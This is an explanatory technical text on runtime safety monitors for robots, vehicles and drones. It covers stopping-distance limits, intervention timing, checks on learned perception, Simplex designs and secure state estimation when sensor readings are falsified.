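Suppose a robot drives at 12 metres per second. It brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second, so it needs

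12²/(2 × 5) + 12 × 0.5 = 14.4 + 6 = 20.4 metres

to stop. Its sensors first detect obstacles at 15 metres. By the time the brakes take effect, 9 metres remain, and the robot hits the obstacle at about 7.3 metres per second. No corrective monitor can avoid this by braking, however quickly it reaches its verdict within that half second.

The robot has to be slower before the obstacle appears. The highest speed *v* from which it can stop within 15 metres satisfies *v*²/10 + *v*/2 = 15, which gives 10 metres per second. A monitor that enforces this limit on the whole route prevents the collision, provided it still brakes when an obstacle comes into view. The same calculation works for other distances:

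| Obstacle first detected at | Braking from 12 m/s | Highest speed that leaves room to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | Stops 4.6 m short | 13.5 m/s |
| 20.4 m | Stops just in time | 12 m/s |
| 15 m | Hits at 7.3 m/s | 10 m/s |
| 10 m | Hits at 10.2 m/s | 7.8 m/s |
| 5 m | Hits at 12 m/s, before the brakes take effect | 5 m/s |

These limits assume a stationary obstacle. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, the speed limit at 15 metres drops to about 8.6 metres per second. The monitor must also block any command that would take the robot above its limit, since acceleration during the delay would lengthen the stopping distance.

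A speed limit lengthens every trip, even when there is no obstacle. At 10 metres per second a kilometre takes 100 seconds, compared with 83 at 12. Braking adds time only when something is in the way. Where the sensors can detect obstacles 25 metres ahead, correction by braking is enough, and a limit of 10 would slow trips unnecessarily. A monitor could apply the limit only near blind corners if it had a map of them.

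Some actions commit the machine for a while, which adds to the time needed to correct them. Opening the tank's valve commits the machine for three seconds, which is too long for the monitor to correct the opening afterwards, so the monitor has to prevent it.

### Reversible harm and available actions

A monitor can safely correct a violation after it happens if the violation has not yet caused harm. For example, a robot that briefly exceeds its speed limit on an empty floor can simply slow down again. If the robot hits a person, slowing down afterwards does not undo the injury, so the monitor must act before contact. Masson describes a 2013 proposal by Kane and Koopman that allows brief violations of safety rules to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. This makes sense only for rules that can be broken briefly without causing harm.

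Correction can be physically harmless and still end the task. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that a failure may leave a robot unable to continue its original plan. A robot that drops a cup and stops has harmed nobody, but it now needs a new plan or a person's help.

Prevention by refusal requires that the system be safe without the refused command. This is usually true of a parked robot. It is not true of a helicopter, which has to keep flying. Masson mentions a helicopter system that carries a library of emergency flight paths, prepared beforehand because computing one in flight was probably infeasible. The monitor can then correct the flight by selecting a path from the library. (Even on the ground a stop can do harm, for instance when a robot is pressing someone against a wall.)

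If no safe action exists in some state, the monitor has to keep the system from getting there. A properly computed shield does this automatically, because *W* contains only states with at least one safe action. But *W* may not include the starting state. When Brorholt and colleagues divided the oil pump's states too coarsely, for example, their method found no safe strategy, and they needed a finer division before they could build a shield.

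### False alarms and uncertain readings

Some unnecessary interventions are much more disruptive than others. In *OperAItor*, six of the eleven interlocks also shut down the whole plant, which ends the simulated run. The other five take a protective action and let the plant continue. It would be sensible to require stronger evidence for a shutdown than for opening a valve.

A simple calculation shows how much stronger. Let *p* be the probability that harm will follow if the monitor does nothing, *H* the cost of that harm and *C* the cost of a needless intervention. If the intervention would avert the harm, it is worthwhile on average when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

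*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

If a brief slowdown is a thousandth as bad as a collision, the monitor should slow the robot as soon as the probability of a collision exceeds about 0.1 per cent. If an emergency stop is a tenth as bad as a collision, perhaps because the load falls off, the threshold is about 9 per cent. The monitor should therefore favour mild interventions when its readings are uncertain.

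A monitor that guarantees safety cannot use this rule alone. It has to act at the last recoverable state, even if harm is unlikely, because it could not prevent the harm later. The F-16's 1.5-second criterion reflects the same tension, since its designers wanted the system to intervene late enough not to annoy the pilot but early enough to work.

### A robot arm with a protective stop

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how the timing of an intervention affects its results. The experiments used a simulated robot arm controlled by a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The arm had three tasks: opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped region around its workspace.

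The monitor used a learned function *B* that should not rise on average while the arm is working normally. It kept a score *M*, which started at 1 and changed at every step:

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ × (1 + λₜ(*B*ₜ₊₁ − *B*ₜ)).

The factor λₜ is like a gambler's stake on a rise in *B*, and the monitor sets it using only past observations. If *B* behaves as it should, the gambler cannot expect to profit, and the probability that the score ever reaches 10 is at most 10 per cent. A high score is therefore evidence that something has changed, but it is not a direct prediction that the arm will leave the box.

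The researchers introduced six faults. Three rotated the arm's movement commands by 90, 137 or 180 degrees, and one combined the 90-degree rotation with a dead zone in which small commands had no effect. The other two pushed the hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons. With ten starting positions for each task, this made 180 faulty runs of up to 15 seconds. When the monitor raised an alarm, a protective stop set the motion command to zero and locked the joints.

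The stop reduced the number of runs in which the arm left the box from 83 of 180 to 19. In one run with the wine bottle, the alarm came at step 154, which was 2.6 seconds before the arm would have left the box at step 206.

The main experiment used a threshold that was low at the start and rose to 10. The researchers repeated it with a constant threshold and with one that started very high:

| Alarm threshold during the run | Runs with an alarm | Runs that left the box | Tasks completed |
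|---|---|---|---|
| No protective stop | Not applicable | 83 | 12 |
| Rising from 3.7 to 10 | 137 | 19 | 10 |
| Constant at 10 | 131 | 40 | 10 |
| Falling from 546 to 10 | 63 | 65 | 12 |

Demanding strong evidence early in the run was a poor tradeoff in this experiment. It saved two tasks, but the arm left the box in 46 more runs than with the rising threshold.

However, at least 54 of the 137 alarms with the rising threshold came in runs where the arm would have stayed inside the box without a stop. With the 10-newton push, for example, the arm never left the box, yet the monitor stopped 15 of the 30 runs, and the number of completed tasks fell from 12 to 10.

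The faults had already ruined most of the tasks, so stopping early could cause few further failures. A working robot runs without faults most of the time, and the false alarm rate matters more during those periods. Cao and colleagues saw no alarms in 30 fault-free runs, but with so few runs the true rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. The theoretical guarantee is weaker for the rising threshold, with a false alarm rate of at most about 27 per cent per run, compared with at most 10 per cent for the other two.

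Most of the remaining exits happened because the arm moved too fast. In some runs it left the box after 35 to 39 steps (less than two seconds), before the monitor had gathered enough evidence. A limit on the arm's speed might have given the monitor more time, much as the limit of 10 metres per second does for the robot with 15 metres of visibility.

### Early and mild, or late and forceful?

Designers disagree about how early a monitor should intervene. Alshiekh and colleagues want a shield to leave the agent alone until an action could endanger safety. This gives the agent the most freedom, but the first intervention can also be the most forceful. The safety filter from the previous section starts limiting acceleration much earlier and increases the braking gradually.

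The robot-arm study supports intervening early, and the car-following study shows that frequent intervention can go with lower cost. Neither settles when a monitor should intervene, because the arm's early intervention was a complete stop, not a mild correction, and the car's shield intervened more often but not necessarily earlier. Late intervention seems best when the model is accurate, the brakes are dependable and a needless intervention would be disruptive. The case for acting early is much stronger when visibility is poor and a mild response would cause little disruption.

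Designers can also combine the two with graded responses. *LeanSafeHRC* slows a robot in response to a warning and stops it only when the risk is higher. It proves, for representative cases, that reduced speed, the protective stop and the emergency stop are each the least restrictive response the rules permit at its level of risk. People still have to write the rules, and the proofs do not show that the reduced speed is slow enough to prevent an injury.

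Kane and Koopman propose trying a soft stop before a hard stop. The controller carries out the soft stop, so it may not work if the controller has failed. If the system does not reach the expected safe state, a more reliable hard stop takes over. Masson also describes a related 2015 design by Bloem and colleagues, in which the monitor may correct the controller's output for a fixed number of steps while changing as little as possible. If another violation threatens during those steps, the monitor stops minimizing changes and only enforces safety.

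A soft stop must begin early enough to leave room for a hard stop if it fails. Suppose the robot is travelling at 12 metres per second and brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, after the usual half-second delay. It needs 42 metres to stop, about twice as far as with full braking, so the monitor requests the soft stop 42 metres from the obstacle. If the controller has crashed and does not respond, the robot continues at the same speed. It travels 18 metres during the half-second delay and the further second the monitor takes to detect that it is not slowing down, which leaves 24 metres to the obstacle. The hard stop takes 20.4 metres, so the robot stops 3.6 metres short of the obstacle. If the monitor took another third of a second to detect the failure, the robot would hit it.

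## What if the sensors are wrong?

A monitor that requests a soft stop 42 metres from an obstacle has to measure that distance. Yet *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) points out that traditional monitors check a system's decisions and often assume its estimate of the world is correct.

Suppose the vehicle in the wall example is 8 metres from the wall, moving at 4.5 metres per second. It brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs about 10 metres to stop. If its sensor reports 12 metres, the monitor applies its rule correctly to the wrong distance, computes *h* = 2 × 12 − 4.5² = 3.75, and does not intervene. The true value of *h* is −4.25, which means the vehicle can no longer avoid the wall.

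### When the monitor shares the controller's perception

In a self-driving car, distances usually come from *perception* software, which turns camera images and laser measurements into a list of objects. If the controller and the monitor both rely on this list and a lorry is missing from it, the controller can plan a path through the lorry and the monitor will find the path clear, even if it runs on its own processor. The monitor can still catch planning errors, such as steering towards a lorry that is on the list.

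A monitor and the system it checks can share a source of error in ways that aren't obvious. The monitor may have its own detection software but use the same camera as the system, so dirt on the lens affects both. Even if the monitor has its own camera, fog will affect both cameras. Engineers therefore have to trace the data used by both back to the sensors and the conditions they work in.

### Catching a broken sensor

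The simplest defence is to check whether a reading is plausible. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) applies such checks to a neural network that helps a simulated aircraft taxi along a runway. The network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off. One rule requires the heading estimate to stay within 10 degrees either way, except for lapses shorter than two seconds. Another could allow no more than three such lapses in 20 seconds.

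This tolerance avoids needless alarms, but the aircraft keeps moving in the meantime. At 5 metres per second, the speed limit in the example, it covers 10 metres in two seconds and would drift 1.7 metres sideways if it were 10 degrees off course. A car travelling at 30 metres per second with the same error would drift more than 10 metres, so the same tolerance would be far too generous on a motorway.

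A monitor can also check how fast readings change. If a robot approaches a wall at 10 metres per second and measures the distance ten times a second, each reading should be about a metre shorter than the last. A reading that is 15 metres longer is suspicious. One that is 15 metres shorter may also be a fault, but a person may have just stepped in front of the robot, so the monitor can't simply discard it.

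Sensors can also stop sending data. *Heartbeat* checks detect this by testing whether messages arrive at regular intervals. Casimiro, Gouveia and Rufino describe one version in *Enforcing Timeliness and Safety in Mission-Critical Systems*. Their safety kernel, developed in the KARYON project, records late messages but declares an input unreliable only after a set number of failures in a row. It accepts the input again only after a run of successes.

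None of these checks catches wrong sensor values that look reasonable. For example, a range sensor that always reads 2 metres too long passes all of them. To find that error, the monitor needs something to compare the reading with.

### Comparing different sensors

A second sensor of the same type reveals many random breakdowns, but it has the same weaknesses as the first, so a sensor of a different type is more useful. Ferreira and colleagues describe one monitor that compares a network's interpretation of a camera image with laser measurements, and another that uses a second camera to find objects the first detector missed. Such comparisons work well for checking shapes and distances but are less useful for identifying objects, because a simple distance sensor doesn't measure what an object is.

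When two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the monitor may have no way to tell which. With three, it can use the middle reading, so a single wild value has little effect. It can also act on the shortest distance any of them reports. This protects against an obstacle that one sensor misses, but it makes the monitor brake for every phantom obstacle that any sensor produces. (All these comparisons assume accidental errors. Someone who falsifies readings on purpose can choose values that agree.)

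### Making room for measurement error

Even working sensors are slightly inaccurate. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) points out that overestimating the distance to an obstacle can make a car brake too late, while underestimating it makes the car brake too early, which wastes time but doesn't cause it to hit that obstacle. Guaranteeing that the car will brake in time therefore requires a firm upper limit on overestimation, and the monitor has to be designed as if the error were always that large.

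The machine in an earlier example needed 15 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. If its range sensor may read up to 2 metres too long, the monitor has to act when the reading is 17 metres. If the true speed could also be 10.5 metres per second when the speed sensor reports 10, the machine needs 16.3 metres to stop, and the threshold rises to 18.3 metres.

The size of a sensor's error can change during operation, and Casimiro and colleagues' kernel is designed for this. Each function has several levels of service, with rules for when the system may use each one. In their example, a vehicle may keep a shorter distance from objects ahead only while the validity score of its sensor data is above 70. Otherwise, the kernel switches to a longer distance that designers have shown to be sufficient with poorer data. The minimum distance might be 17 metres with good readings and 25 metres with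 poorer ones.

This works only if the score falls when the data get worse. If a sensor's software reports high validity in fog, the monitor would keep the shorter distance. This is a serious concern with neural networks, which can be wrong with high confidence.

A wider margin is also no help if the system misses an obstacle altogether, because there is then no distance to correct.

### Why nobody can write the rule over pixels

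A monitor can check the safety invariant "do not hit a pedestrian" only if it has a way to locate pedestrians. Ferreira and colleagues illustrate the problem with an emergency braking system that should stop for pedestrians but only slow down slightly for moving vehicles. A simple laser signal doesn't reliably distinguish the two, and stopping for everything would make the car nearly useless. A camera image contains the necessary information, but only as millions of brightness values. The same pedestrian produces different values in shade, in a red coat or half a metre to the left, and nobody knows how to write a formula that covers all these cases.

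Engineers therefore use a trained network to find pedestrians, and the monitor has to check the network. It can do this at several points:

| What the monitor reads | How it can detect trouble | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The network's input | A second network, trained to reconstruct normal images, reconstructs this one badly | It may find different images difficult from those the main network finds difficult |
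| Values inside the network | The pattern of active units differs from those recorded in training | The best layer to watch varies from case to case |
| The network's output | An object appears and disappears between video frames, or several networks disagree | The output contains less detail, and running several networks takes time |
| Another sensor | Laser points don't fit the objects the network reports | It helps mainly with shape and position |

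A network can also estimate its own uncertainty, for example by running several times with random parts switched off and comparing the answers. Ferreira and colleagues write that a reliable uncertainty estimate would in theory be enough for a good monitor, but that existing methods are either too slow for real-time use or too unreliable for safety-critical systems.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

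Much of the research on such monitors aims to detect inputs unlike the training data, which are often a sensible warning sign. The taxiing network studied by He and colleagues worked satisfactorily only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m., so even a monitor that only checked the time would have been useful. The network had learned from bright images, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's own shadow was visible on the runway.

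A network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. If it finds every pedestrian in its first snowstorm, an alarm about the snow is unnecessary. If it misses a pedestrian on a sunny street like thousands in its training data, a test for unfamiliar images probably won't catch the error. Ferreira and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should judge monitors by how well they detect the network's wrong predictions.

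Work by He and colleagues on dirty lenses supports this. They covered parts of the camera image with a black square and found that the network still worked well for many positions of the square. The risk of failure was high mainly when the square was near the horizon or close to the front wheel, where the network probably detected the centre line. A monitor that flagged any dirt would raise many false alarms, so theirs compares the position of the dirt with a map of the risky areas.

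A running monitor cannot measure some errors directly, so it still has to rely on substitutes, such as how unfamiliar an input is. The argument is therefore strongest as advice on testing monitors. Engineers can go further and count only the errors that matter for safety. They would count a missed pedestrian, for example, but might not count a tree mistaken for a street lamp.

### What recent tests found

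Results so far are mixed. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't yet show which methods work best, because studies use different tests and sometimes contradict each other. In an earlier comparison by some of the same researchers, most monitors that looked for unfamiliar inputs had many false alarms and missed detections when used to catch the network's errors. But the survey also describes an aircraft-taxiing experiment in which a system with four combined monitors kept the aircraft on the runway every time the network would have steered it off.

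*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) also combines two monitors, one that looks for disagreements between perception models and one that looks for unfamiliar scenes. Both found such cases, but the evaluation was qualitative and tested each monitor separately, so it gives no error rates. Engineers can also improve a monitor with records of simulated driving, as *EvoEye* (2026) does for highway cut-ins and unprotected intersections.

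In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) trained a second network to estimate the range of true situations that could have produced each reading. The car then acts on the riskiest situation in that range, so the system doesn't have to decide whether a particular reading is wrong. If the camera software reports a gap of 20 metres but the true gap could be anywhere from 16 to 23, the car drives as if it were 16.

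The test covered 54 combinations of three tracks, six weather conditions and three steering methods in a driving simulator. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but only in the nine with clear skies when it used its learned perception. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and these runs took on average 2.8 per cent longer than with perfect perception.

In the remaining 12, the true situation was sometimes outside the estimated range. On new test data, the range contained the true situation 91.2 per cent of the time. A car that took ten readings a second would act on a wrong range almost once a second, although many of these errors would be harmless. The correction rescued all 15 unsafe cases with one steering method but only six with another.

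### A simple detector beside the learned one

A monitor that needs much less information can avoid relying on the learned detector. To avoid a collision, a car has to know how far away an object is and which part of the road it blocks, but not whether it is a van or a cow. Bansal and colleagues built Perception Simplex around this observation. The learned software drives the car, while a much simpler detector looks for obstacles with *LiDAR*, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams.

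The simple detector looks at how the surface slopes from one laser point to the next. A road is nearly flat, so if the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the detector treats the point as part of an obstacle. Because this is plain geometry, the researchers could work out what the detector is certain to find. The beams spread out with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller. Detection is guaranteed if

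height ≥ *k* × distance + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the laser and how it is mounted.

If the simple detector finds an obstacle that the learned one has missed, and the car could hit it before it is able to stop, the monitor brakes. For this to work, the car must be slow enough to stop within the guaranteed detection distance. Let *D* be that distance minus a safety margin, *a* the braking deceleration and *L* the computing delay. Solving the earlier stopping-distance formula for speed gives the limit

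*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*.

In the simulated car, this limit came to 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 kilometres per hour. That speed implies a *D* of only about 21 metres, although the laser had a range of 100 metres. *D* is so short because the calculation used an obstacle only 0.75 metres high, the back of a saloon car. The calculation also assumed a delay of 0.01 seconds, but the worst computing times measured for the detector and the fault handling add up to 0.048 seconds. That delay would lower the limit only slightly, to 17.4 metres per second.

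The guarantee covers obstacles that are standing still or moving away. Below the speed limit, and as long as the detector's conditions hold, the car will not hit such an obstacle if it is tall enough, even if the learned detector misses it. In 2,400 simulated runs at different speeds and distances, the car with a faulty learned detector did as well below the limit as one that braked fully from the start. Above the limit, it collided more often than the car that braked immediately.

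They also ran the simple detector on 16 clear-weather scenes of real roads from Waymo's public data. Of 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison marked 163 as missed. The researchers inspected these by hand and concluded that the detector had found them all. They attributed 153 of the apparent misses to inaccurate labels in the data and the other ten to the detector splitting one vehicle into two. The same vehicle counts again in every frame, so the number of separate obstacles was much smaller than 7,565.

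Weather is a serious limitation. The researchers' rule of thumb is that haze cuts the laser's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. A range of 100 metres would become 10 in haze, which lowers the speed limit to about 12 metres per second. In dense fog the range would be 1 metre. The laser on the simulated car was 2.3 metres above the road, so its beams wouldn't reach the ground and the guarantee would no longer hold.

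### Letting the simple detector use some learned information

Perception Simplex brakes for some obstacles that are not in the car's way, because its simple detector has no information about lanes. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the monitor use the learned software's lane detection. The monitor brakes if an obstacle that the learned software missed is in the car's own lane. If the obstacle is in a neighbouring lane, the monitor only releases the throttle, and it ignores obstacles further away.

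Safety standards normally forbid a monitor to use unverified information like this. The paper argues that whether a monitor may use it should depend on where it comes from. Suppose the learned obstacle detector receives images from a program that cleans them up, and this program erases a pedestrian. If the monitor used the same cleaned images, it would miss the pedestrian too. The paper therefore bars the monitor from using anything that feeds into the detector it checks. The monitor can use lane detection because the obstacle detector doesn't depend on it, so a fault in the obstacle detector alone still cannot get past the monitor.

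In the tests, a simulated car approached a stationary obstacle that its learned software had missed. Each design had ten runs with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten with it in a neighbouring lane:

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | Collision in every run | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
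| Perception Simplex | No collisions | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | No collisions | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car stopped safely under both monitored designs but never finished the route. In another simulator, the monitor could also send the missed obstacle's location to the planning software, and the car then completed 29 of 39 runs, often by changing lanes in time.

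These improvements depend on correct lane detection. If the software wrongly places an obstacle in the next lane, Synergistic Simplex may only release the throttle where Perception Simplex would have braked. The paper argues that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, and that neither design guarantees safety in that case. That is fair with respect to the formal guarantee, but the paper's formulas show a higher risk for Synergistic Simplex when both detectors fail. In the tests, both outputs came from a single network using the same camera and laser data, so one fault could plausibly affect both.

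The tests also assumed that every sensor worked. A verified detector removes the need to trust the neural network's obstacle detection, but it still depends on the laser working correctly.

### Acting or abstaining under doubt

When there is reason to doubt a monitor's readings, acting on them may cause an accident by making the vehicle brake hard for nothing, but not acting removes the protection when the controller may be working with bad data too. Ferreira and colleagues note that the usual responses are to brake or to hand control to a person. Braking can be dangerous on a motorway, and a driver may not be able to react within the second available.

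Sometimes one action is safe whichever reading is right. A delivery robot in an empty corridor, for example, can stop. Miao and colleagues' method relies on the same idea, since a response that is safe in the riskiest situation should also be safe in milder ones. This approach fails when the dangers lie in opposite directions. If there may be a lorry ahead and a car is certainly close behind, neither braking hard nor driving on is safe in every case.

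The choice then depends on which risk is greater, and for how long. Suppose a car's forward sensor fails on a motorway, where an immediate hard stop has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a collision and driving on has a 1 in 10,000 chance for every ten seconds. If the collisions would be equally bad, driving on is much safer at first, but after about eight minutes its accumulated risk is as high as that of the hard stop. The car should therefore use the time to slow down gently and pull off the road. Abstaining makes sense here only temporarily, and the monitor needs a deadline for ending it.

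It also matters whether anyone else can take over. The F-16's monitor can stay inactive when a subsystem it needs has failed, because a pilot is flying the aircraft. A driverless car has no such backup, so it needs a second source of information good enough to bring it to a stop somewhere safe. It also has to drive slowly enough for that source to suffice when the main one fails. Casimiro and colleagues build this requirement into their design by assuming that the lowest level of service is always available. If designers cannot meet the requirement, neither acting nor staying inactive will be reliably safe once the sensor fails.

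## What if sensor readings are falsified on purpose?

A faulty range sensor that reads 2 metres too long does so whether or not a wall is nearby, but an attacker can leave the readings correct for months and add the 2 metres only when the robot is approaching a wall.

Deliberate falsification undermines the usual argument for a second sensor. If two independent sensors each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong at a given moment, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million, and the chance that they agree on the same wrong distance is even smaller. But an attacker with access to both can make them agree on a false distance, and can choose when to do it. Signing the data does not solve the problem, because authentication shows which device sent a reading but not whether the reading is true (Al-Eryani, 2026, *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*).

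Falsified readings can contain errors of any size and pattern, so researchers assume a limit on how many sensors the attacker can reach. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) calls this the only practical assumption. Most of the work also assumes that the set of falsified sensors stays the same while the monitor estimates the system's state, because taking over a sensor usually takes longer than the estimation. Researchers often assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the system's equations, true state and defences.

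### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

Suppose three perfectly accurate sensors measure the distance to a wall, and at most one of their readings is falsified. If the readings are 8, 8 and 12 metres, the distance must be 8, because 12 would mean that two readings were falsified. If there were only two sensors and they reported 8 and 12, either reading could be the falsified one.

The general result depends on what the sensors measure as well as how many there are. A system is *observable* if its readings over a short period, together with the known commands and equations of motion, determine its state. One distance sensor makes the vehicle at the wall observable, since its speed follows from successive distances, but a speed sensor alone does not, because it gives no starting position. A system is *k-sparse observable* if it stays observable when any *k* sensors are removed. Three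 distance sensors make the vehicle 2-sparse observable, but one distance sensor and two speed sensors do not make it even 1-sparse observable, because the sensor removed could be the one that measures distance.

Exact recovery of the state with *s* falsified sensors is possible if and only if the system is 2*s*-sparse observable. Ballotta and colleagues credit this result to Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2014) and to Shoukry and Tabuada (2016). The argument for a system with *p* sensors is short:

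1. The monitor looks for a state that fits the readings of at least *p* − *s* sensors. The true state always does.
2. If some other state also fits *p* − *s* sensors, at least *p* − 2*s* sensors must fit both states.
3. If any *p* − 2*s* sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be identical.

If an attacker falsifies *s* of a system's *p* sensors, and *p* − 2*s* sensors are not always enough to determine the system's state, the attacker may be able to make a false state fit the readings as well as the true one. Once half of the sensors are falsified, *p* − 2*s* is zero and there may be no sensor whose reading fits both states. Exact recovery of the state is then impossible in any system, however good its sensors.

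*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) derives the same condition from the theory of error-correcting codes, which repair data damaged in transmission. It shows that a θ-sparse observable system can detect up to θ false sensors but can correct for them only if there are fewer than (θ + 1)/2. With two distance sensors, θ is 1, so the monitor can detect one false sensor but can't correct for it.

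Real sensors are noisy, so a small difference between readings, such as 8.00 and 8.05 metres, is not evidence of an attack. Mishra and colleagues therefore estimate the state separately from each group of sensors that could be free of false readings, then check over a period of time whether the group's readings fit its own estimate. In a simulated system with five sensors, two of them falsified, only one of the ten groups of three passed, and it was the group with no falsified sensors. A vehicle keeps moving while the check runs. The check also takes a lot of computing, because 15 sensors with five false ones give 3,003 groups. A more selective search was about ten times faster at that size.

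### Can anything beat the half limit?

Liu (2025) argues in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* that the limit is too strict and that *s*-sparse observability is enough, even if half or more of the sensors give false readings.

The paper first shows that calculating a state from every group of sensors that might be untouched produces a list that includes the true state. Liu acknowledges that this alone does not identify which state is the true one. The proposed method therefore uses smaller groups, so that the true state appears in the list several times, and picks the value that repeats.

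If two of four distance sensors are falsified and the other two correctly read 8 metres, this method works when the false readings are 12 and 15 metres. But if the attacker sets both false readings to 12, the method cannot determine which pair is correct.

Liu assumes a known linear model without noise, a fixed set of falsified sensors, and an attacker who does not manage to make the false states agree. The last assumption is the weak one, although Liu considers such agreement very hard to arrange because the attacker would have to know the system's equations and find false values that fit together. In the paper's main example, the method recovers the state with four of six sensors false, but those false signals were not designed to agree. A second method discards candidate states that do not move as the equations require, so it fails if the false readings describe a motion the system could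 have made.

Liu also shows that the true state can always be recovered if it is guaranteed to fill more than half of the list. In the six-sensor example, the true state was guaranteed only two of the six places, and a little algebra shows that its guaranteed share never exceeds half when at least half of the sensors are false. The half limit therefore still holds against the all-knowing attacker assumed in its proof. Liu's methods could be useful against a less capable attacker, but a safety guarantee should not depend on the attacker's lack of skill.

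A better way past the limit is to include some sensors the attacker cannot reach. If these determine the state on their own, the monitor can ignore all the others. Al-Eryani shows that the benefit can grow abruptly, using a simulated mobile network in which a learned controller balances the load between six cells and a monitor can hand control to a fallback. Six of the monitor's readings come from phones, which an attacker might own, and the rest come from counters inside the base stations. With two trusted counters, the monitor could tolerate one false reading from the phones, and adding a third let it tolerate false values in all six.

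### Acting without knowing which reading is true

As with accidental errors, a monitor doesn't have to identify the false sensor if one action is safe whichever reading is right. If the vehicle approaching the wall is moving at 4 metres per second and its two sensors report distances of 8 and 12 metres, the monitor can brake. Miao and colleagues used a trained network to estimate which situations were possible, whereas here the possible states follow from the equations of motion and the assumed number of false sensors.

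*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a *secure safety filter*. The filter first lists every state that fits the readings of at least *p* − *s* sensors. The list is finite if the system is *s*-sparse observable. Otherwise it can be infinite, and the attack may be undetectable. The filter then chooses a command that satisfies the usual safety constraint for every state on the list.

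They prove that a suitable command always exists under four conditions: the system is *s*-sparse observable, fewer than half of the sensors are false, an ordinary filter that knew the state could always find a command, and the remaining uncertainty never affects safety. A drone with a height limit might meet the last condition if the attack leaves only its horizontal position in doubt. The vehicle at the wall does not, because its safety depends on the uncertain distance. Braking happened to work there because both possible states required the same response.

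A monitor cannot always find a command that is safe whichever sensor is correct. Suppose a drone has two navigation units, one of them falsified, and the monitor cannot tell which. The first reports that the drone is 5 metres from the left edge of its permitted area and moving left at 3 metres per second. The second reports that it is 5 metres from the right edge and moving right at the same speed. If the drone can accelerate by at most 1 metre per second squared, it needs 4.5 metres to stop, so it has to push away from the edge almost as hard as it can. The command that saves it in one case sends it over the edge in the other. No monitor can guarantee safety at that point, so it would have had to slow the drone earlier.

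*Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) extends the filter to nonlinear systems, but its guarantee also holds only while a single command is safe for every state on the list.

### The drone tests

In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a quadrotor, first in simulation and then in flight. The drone had to fly between points near the corners of a square without leaving the square. The filter received eight measurements, two copies each of the drone's position and velocity along two horizontal axes, and could tolerate one false measurement. To allow for ordinary noise, it treated each possible state as a small region instead of a point.

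Each test began with an ordinary safety filter. The researchers then falsified one of the position measurements, and later switched on the secure filter. The false signal was a constant value, added noise, a scaled position or a shifted position. In flight, the drone left the 6-metre-wide square under every false signal except added noise. Once the secure filter was on, the drone returned to the square if it had left, and it continued its route in all four cases.

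The shifted signal, which placed the drone 1.5 metres too far to one side, also made the drone keep further from the edge on that side. This is expected, because a position that is always 1.5 metres off still fits the measured velocity, so the filter has to allow for both positions for as long as the attack lasts. A constant or scaled position soon contradicts the velocity, so the filter can rule it out.

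These flights are a much weaker test of the sensors than of the algorithm. The drone carried two flight controllers with separate sensors, but the second set of measurements was a software copy of the first, so the two sets agreed exactly until the researchers altered one. A real attack on one navigation unit could change all four of its measurements at once, but the guarantee covers a change to only one. When the filter finds no safe command, it commands the drone to hover. This was reasonable in the tests, where the flight controller that kept the drone stable still had its own unaltered data. Tan and colleagues say it is hard to verify in general that the filter will always find a safe command.

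### If every sensor is false

An attacker who controls all the sensors can defeat any comparison between them, but may still want to avoid setting off an alarm. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much harm such an attacker can do. In the paper's design, an estimator predicts each reading and raises an alarm if the reading differs from the prediction by more than a threshold. Errors below the threshold can still add up, because the estimator uses each reading to update its next estimate.

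In one example, ordinary disturbances can make the estimate wrong by at most 1.22 units. With the alarm threshold set just high enough to prevent false alarms, an undetected attacker could raise that maximum to 19.37, almost 16 times as much. In simulation, the attack drove the system into an unsafe state when the safety filter used a margin of 1.22, but not when it used a margin of 19.37. The larger margin may, however, prevent much of the system's useful work.

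Designers can also lower the alarm threshold. Based on the paper's figures, lowering it by a quarter would cut the bound to about 15.8. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated systems, a reduction of that size often caused few additional false alarms. But even a threshold of zero would leave a bound of about 5, because the estimator could not use its readings to correct for disturbances. A third option is to have the estimator give less weight to its readings, which limits the attacker but usually makes the estimate less accurate when there is no attack.

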